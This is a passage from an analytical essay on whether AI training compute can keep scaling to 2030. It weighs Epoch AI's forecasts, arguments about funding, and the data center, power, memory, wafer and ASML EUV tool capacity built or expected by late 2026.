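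Epoch AI has become more optimistic about power. *Scaling Intelligence*, its August 2025 white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The upper end is well above the original 6 GW, partly because Epoch AI now expected run lengths to grow more slowly, by 10% to 20% a year. The forecast covers demand and doesn't model whether utilities could meet it, but the paper also described more than 50 GW of American AI capacity as plausible by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 model. By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", according to its overview page *AI energy use*. It had also outlined a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, although it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

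In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, so training got a third of the total instead of the 80% assumed in the 2024 model. A company with a third of American capacity would then have only 11% of that capacity for training, down from 26%. Combined with the newer estimate of 50 GW, that gives 5.5 GW, close to the 6 GW that a 2e29 run needs. The original conclusion still holds, but partly because the smaller training share and the higher capacity estimate offset each other.

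Actual runs have used an even smaller share. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity while it is running. Runs therefore have a lot of room to grow faster than the total supply, but a company would have to concentrate its chips far more than any had so far.

### Arguments for a slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) accepts most of the technical case but doubts there will be enough money. He calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55x a year since 2022. Computing power per dollar has grown only 1.4x a year, and the rest of the growth comes from higher spending. One of these systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and about $25 billion in 2026. At that pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in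 2030.

Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible but thinks $770 billion "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which is 1.4x a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and another increase of that size would take until about 2050.

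This is a problem for growth in the 2030s more than for Epoch AI's forecast. Nesov expects the $140 billion system to train a model with about 5e28 FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and a run of three and a half months. Two more years of improvement at 1.4x a year would double that to 1e29 for the same money, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double it again to 2e29. Epoch AI's cost estimate is similar, at about $200 billion for a three-month run or half that for a six-month one.

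The objection applies more strongly to Dylan Patel's 1e30. Even if the 2028 system ran in 8-bit for a year, it would reach only about 3.4e29. Getting to 1e30 would take a system costing around $400 billion.

People who replied to Nesov mostly disputed how severe the slowdown would be. One thought that Nvidia would lose most of its profit margin, cutting the cost of a data center by 30% to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving would happen only once and would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years. Another commenter argued that chip production would keep growing 1.3x a year and hardware performance 1.2x, for a combined rate of about 1.56x a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. The commenter conceded that the production figure might be too high in the long run.

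Nesov also doubts there will be enough text. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and they need more training data than dense models for a given amount of compute. He estimates that a very sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times what Epoch AI thought the indexed web contained. Epoch AI had noted that sparse models might exhaust the data sooner, but left them out of its analysis because researchers understood them poorly.

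Long lead times could slow spending even if investors remain willing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will want to see what each large investment earns before making the next, and that larger projects take longer to show results. A company can buy thousands of chips in about half a year, but data centers and fabs take much longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On recent trends, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, the date Aschenbrenner gave for his cluster. Longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

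The same analysis suggests that a company would need new fabs once its investment reached about $300 billion, which is more than the cluster for a 2e29 run would cost. By that estimate, a $400 billion system would need new fabs. For it to be ready in 2028 or 2029, chipmakers would have needed to start building them in about 2024, which Dylan Patel believed they had done.

Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Both rates are faster than the 2.35x a year used in Nesov's projection, although the totals cover much more than one training system. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But its *AI data centers* page includes a June estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle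 would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth depends increasingly on borrowing, cash reserves or new investors.

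## What was built by late 2026, and where supply ran short

When Dylan Patel and Jon Y spoke in October 2024, the largest AI site had about 100,000 H100s. By late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

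### Clusters and training runs

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 |

The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power at one site has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

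Dylan Patel had expected the largest cluster of 2025 to equal about a million H100s, though he left open whether the chips would be in one place. The largest single site had less than half that capacity in December 2025, and Colossus 2 had passed a million by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At the end of 2025, the four largest sites that OpenAI used had about 980,000 H100-equivalents in total, by Epoch AI's count, but it is not clear whether they were ever used together for one training run.

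He forecast a one-gigawatt site in 2026, and two sites reached that size. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing hardware alone), and New Carlisle has 1,037. He also expected 2 to 3 GW across the sites that Microsoft was connecting for OpenAI. Microsoft's four sites have around 1.3 GW, assuming the other three use as much power per unit of computing as the one in Atlanta. Adding Abilene, a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, brings the total to 2.1 GW.

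The largest known training run is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, and matches growth of 4x a year almost exactly. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 3.6e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. A company may well have reached that level without outsiders knowing, because labs disclose little about their newest models.

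The largest sites could handle a run of that size. At 40% of its 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's run in ten days and finish one of 3.6e27 FLOP in ten weeks. A run of 2e29 FLOP is much harder. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. Even at that rate, a 2e29 run would take almost four years at 16-bit precision, or about two years at 8-bit.

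Labs have had other uses for their chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 1e27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 of them. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, concludes that such a run would probably have occupied half the company's GPUs for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also had to serve users and run experiments. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also found that final runs used less than half of research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

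The world's supply of AI chips has kept growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. There were hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its newest generation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total stock grew 2.6x in a year, compared with roughly 3x in 2025.

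### Revenue and spending

Dylan Patel had expected OpenAI to raise $50 billion to $100 billion by early 2025. It announced a raise of $110 billion in early 2026, so he was about right on the amount but a year early. Patel said in March 2026 that, for about four months, suppliers had refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, and that shares in Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had fallen. Jon Y had feared something close to this, but the trouble passed once the money arrived.

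Jon Y had also said that the whole plan depended on GPT-5 being impressive. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of whether a bigger training run would be worthwhile.

Revenue has been a better test. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. That is far below the $200 billion a year that Dwarkesh Patel had suggested as a yardstick, but it is only one company's revenue. Anthropic's costs grew too, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP.

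Much of that money pays for capacity needed in later years. Dylan Patel said the $180 billion Google planned to spend in 2026 included data centers for 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. A year's capital spending is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power opens that year.

By 2026 chips were so scarce that even old ones had risen in price. Dylan Patel had seen AI labs sign contracts to rent H100s for two or three more years at as much as $2.40 an hour, up from about $2 in 2024, though two newer generations of chips should have made them cheaper. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how the shortage affected customers. Anthropic's subscribers used up their limits faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant grew.

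Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4x. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and doesn't account for model size. The technology analyst Evans argued in *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026) that the shortage was temporary, because a single use, software development, had caused most of it and a lot of new capacity was on the way. Both could be right, since demand can't outgrow supply threefold every year for long without rising prices curbing it.

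### Electricity

In March 2026 Dylan Patel said that the United States would add about 20 GW of capacity that year. His figure counts only the power that servers draw, and cooling and other losses would raise it to 24 to 26 GW. Epoch AI's 2024 model projected 30 GW for American AI data centers in 2030, but that is the total built by then, not one year's addition. It is also based on the full load of data centers, which would normally include cooling.

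The total in late 2026 is a better comparison for Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. In September, when it listed 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 99 sites hold about half, the world has a little over 30 GW. Dylan Patel says more than 70% of AI data centers are in America, which would give the country about 22 GW, or 29 GW with cooling and other overhead. On this rough estimate, America already has about as much AI capacity as Epoch AI's original model allowed for 2030.

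The same method makes 20 GW in one year look high. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025 and used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute, which suggests that America had 12 to 15 GW then and has added 7 to 10 GW since. Dylan Patel may have included data centers used for purposes other than AI. The untracked sites may also use more power than their share of compute suggests, because older chips are less efficient.

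Developers got some of this power without waiting for the grid. To start Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. Colossus 2 had no working chips at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by October. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that xAI rented its turbines and had about 460 MW running or under construction for its Memphis sites, with more than 1.1 GW due by the second quarter of 2027. That is less than Colossus 2's computing hardware alone can draw, so the rented turbines cannot be its only source of power at full load.

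On-site generation avoids the queue for a grid connection but adds a wait for turbines. Google's deposits for 2028 and 2029 imply a wait of two to three years. Dwarkesh Patel said the wait for blades for one turbine Elon Musk had looked at ran past 2030.

Only three companies make the large, efficient combined-cycle turbines, but Dylan Patel said data centers could also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. He counted 16 suppliers of gas generating equipment. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thought data center owners could afford $3,500. He expected about half of new data center capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

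He also saw spare capacity on the grid. Utilities build for the hottest hours of the year, when demand runs 10% to 20% above average. He argued that data centers could use about 20% of the American grid, or 200 GW, if there were enough batteries or backup plants to cover those hours. He admitted that the regulation would not be easy.

Labor is the weaker part of Dylan Patel's case. Abilene had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, so building 100 GW at once in the same way would take more than 400,000. Dwarkesh Patel said the US has 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agreed that labor was a "humongous constraint" and expected companies to ship large ready-made sections of data centers from factories in Asia. His evidence that equipment makers can keep up is "hundreds of gigawatts" of orders in his firm's data, which doesn't show that the equipment will be delivered.

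China's position fits his 2024 claim that it had power but lacked chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The site has about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had reached 130,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026. He also suggested that Beijing could match any one American lab by 2026 if it pooled the country's chips. That now looks optimistic, though Beijing did not try pooling on that scale.

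### Wafers and memory

By March 2026, Dylan Patel thought chips had replaced power and data centers as the tightest limit. AI companies had grown for years by taking over factory capacity used for phones and PCs, but that capacity was running out because Nvidia was now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI chips, were sold out. When Google realized in late 2025 that it needed many more of its own AI chips, called TPUs, TSMC said it could supply perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026. Google had to fill some of its data centers with Nvidia's chips instead. Nvidia had done better by ordering early and accepting contracts it couldn't cancel.

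Dylan Patel said TSMC also preferred to give capacity to customers making ordinary processors, because it saw that business as steadier than AI. He said companies all along the supply chain were similarly hesitant, each building less than its customers asked for. Jon Y had predicted in 2024 that the hard part would be convincing the semiconductor industry in 2026 and 2027, and he was largely right.

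The memory shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building fabs. They started again only after prices rose, and the new fabs won't add much before late 2027 or 2028. Dylan Patel said ordinary memory had gone from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, which adds roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. He expected phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. If so, some of the memory capacity still used for phones could shift to AI.

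HBM makes the shortage worse because an HBM wafer holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory. AI chips could use ordinary memory, but they would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly. The newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through a 13-millimeter stretch of the chip's edge. Ordinary memory moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same space, at most a twentieth as much.

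In 2024, Epoch AI correctly expected a memory shortage but was not concerned enough about wafer supply. Its forecast allocated 20% of leading-edge wafers to data center GPUs, which now looks too low. Dwarkesh Patel quoted SemiAnalysis figures that give Nvidia more than 70% of 3-nanometer wafers by 2027, although leading-edge wafers also include TSMC's 5- and 2-nanometer lines. Epoch AI's forecast of total output has been more accurate. Its assumptions imply growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year, and the actual rate since 2024 is 2.5x.

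Supply also loosened for some buyers during 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second. Because the newer TPUs were more powerful, the total computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### How many chips ASML's machines allow

Dylan Patel expected the shortage to move again by 2028 or 2029, to ASML's EUV tools. He estimated that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The memory and 5-nanometer wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

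A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt, which he rounded up to 3.5

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these tools. ASML could make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to around 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 GW a year. The 3.5 tools needed to supply one gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center costs about $50 billion.

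The world was adding 20 to 30 GW a year when he said this, so even his ceiling allows annual additions to grow roughly eightfold by 2030, or about 1.7x a year. If chips also keep doing 1.28x more work per watt each year, new computing power could still grow about 2.2x a year under an EUV shortage, compared with 2.5x now.

Not every tool will go to AI. If 60% to 80% of them did, the share Dylan Patel guessed for TSMC's newest lines, the ceiling would be 120 to 160 GW a year, and new computing power would roughly double each year.

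Faster tools would raise the ceiling, but he left them out for simplicity. ASML has more than doubled the speed of its machines since the early models and plans to double the power of their light source. If the roughly 430 tools it adds by 2030 were 50% faster than the existing ones, for example, the ceiling would rise to about 260 GW.

Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for chip supply. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter, and Dylan Patel said that running them at two watts might make them only 20% faster. Chips from the same wafers would then draw 400 GW but provide only 20% more computing power.

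Dwarkesh Patel asked whether companies could go back to 7-nanometer factories, which can use older machines to print chip patterns. He noted that Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the 7-nanometer A100 at 16-bit precision, and that part of the gain comes from better design. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger, because models run across many chips and lose time whenever data moves between them. As an example, he cited a 20-fold difference between the H100's generation and the next one, Blackwell, when serving certain models quickly. But he said both generations use the same manufacturing process, so the example mostly shows the value of better design and networking. He acknowledged that engineers could apply some of those improvements to chips made in older factories, and thought companies might do so if they became desperate enough for computing power.

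Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically, which would get more bits from each EUV pass. He expected this around the end of the decade or just after, probably too late to change much by 2030.

The estimate depends most on how many tools ASML can build, and their production is much harder to expand than that of electrical transformers. Each tool needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, mainly from the German firm Zeiss, where Dylan Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months putting it back together.

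But he also said that ASML and its suppliers had not tried to expand on a large scale because they didn't believe the demand was coming. That makes the limit for 2028 fairly firm, since those tools depend on parts and people already in place. ASML and Zeiss could still raise the number for 2030 if they decided to expand soon enough.
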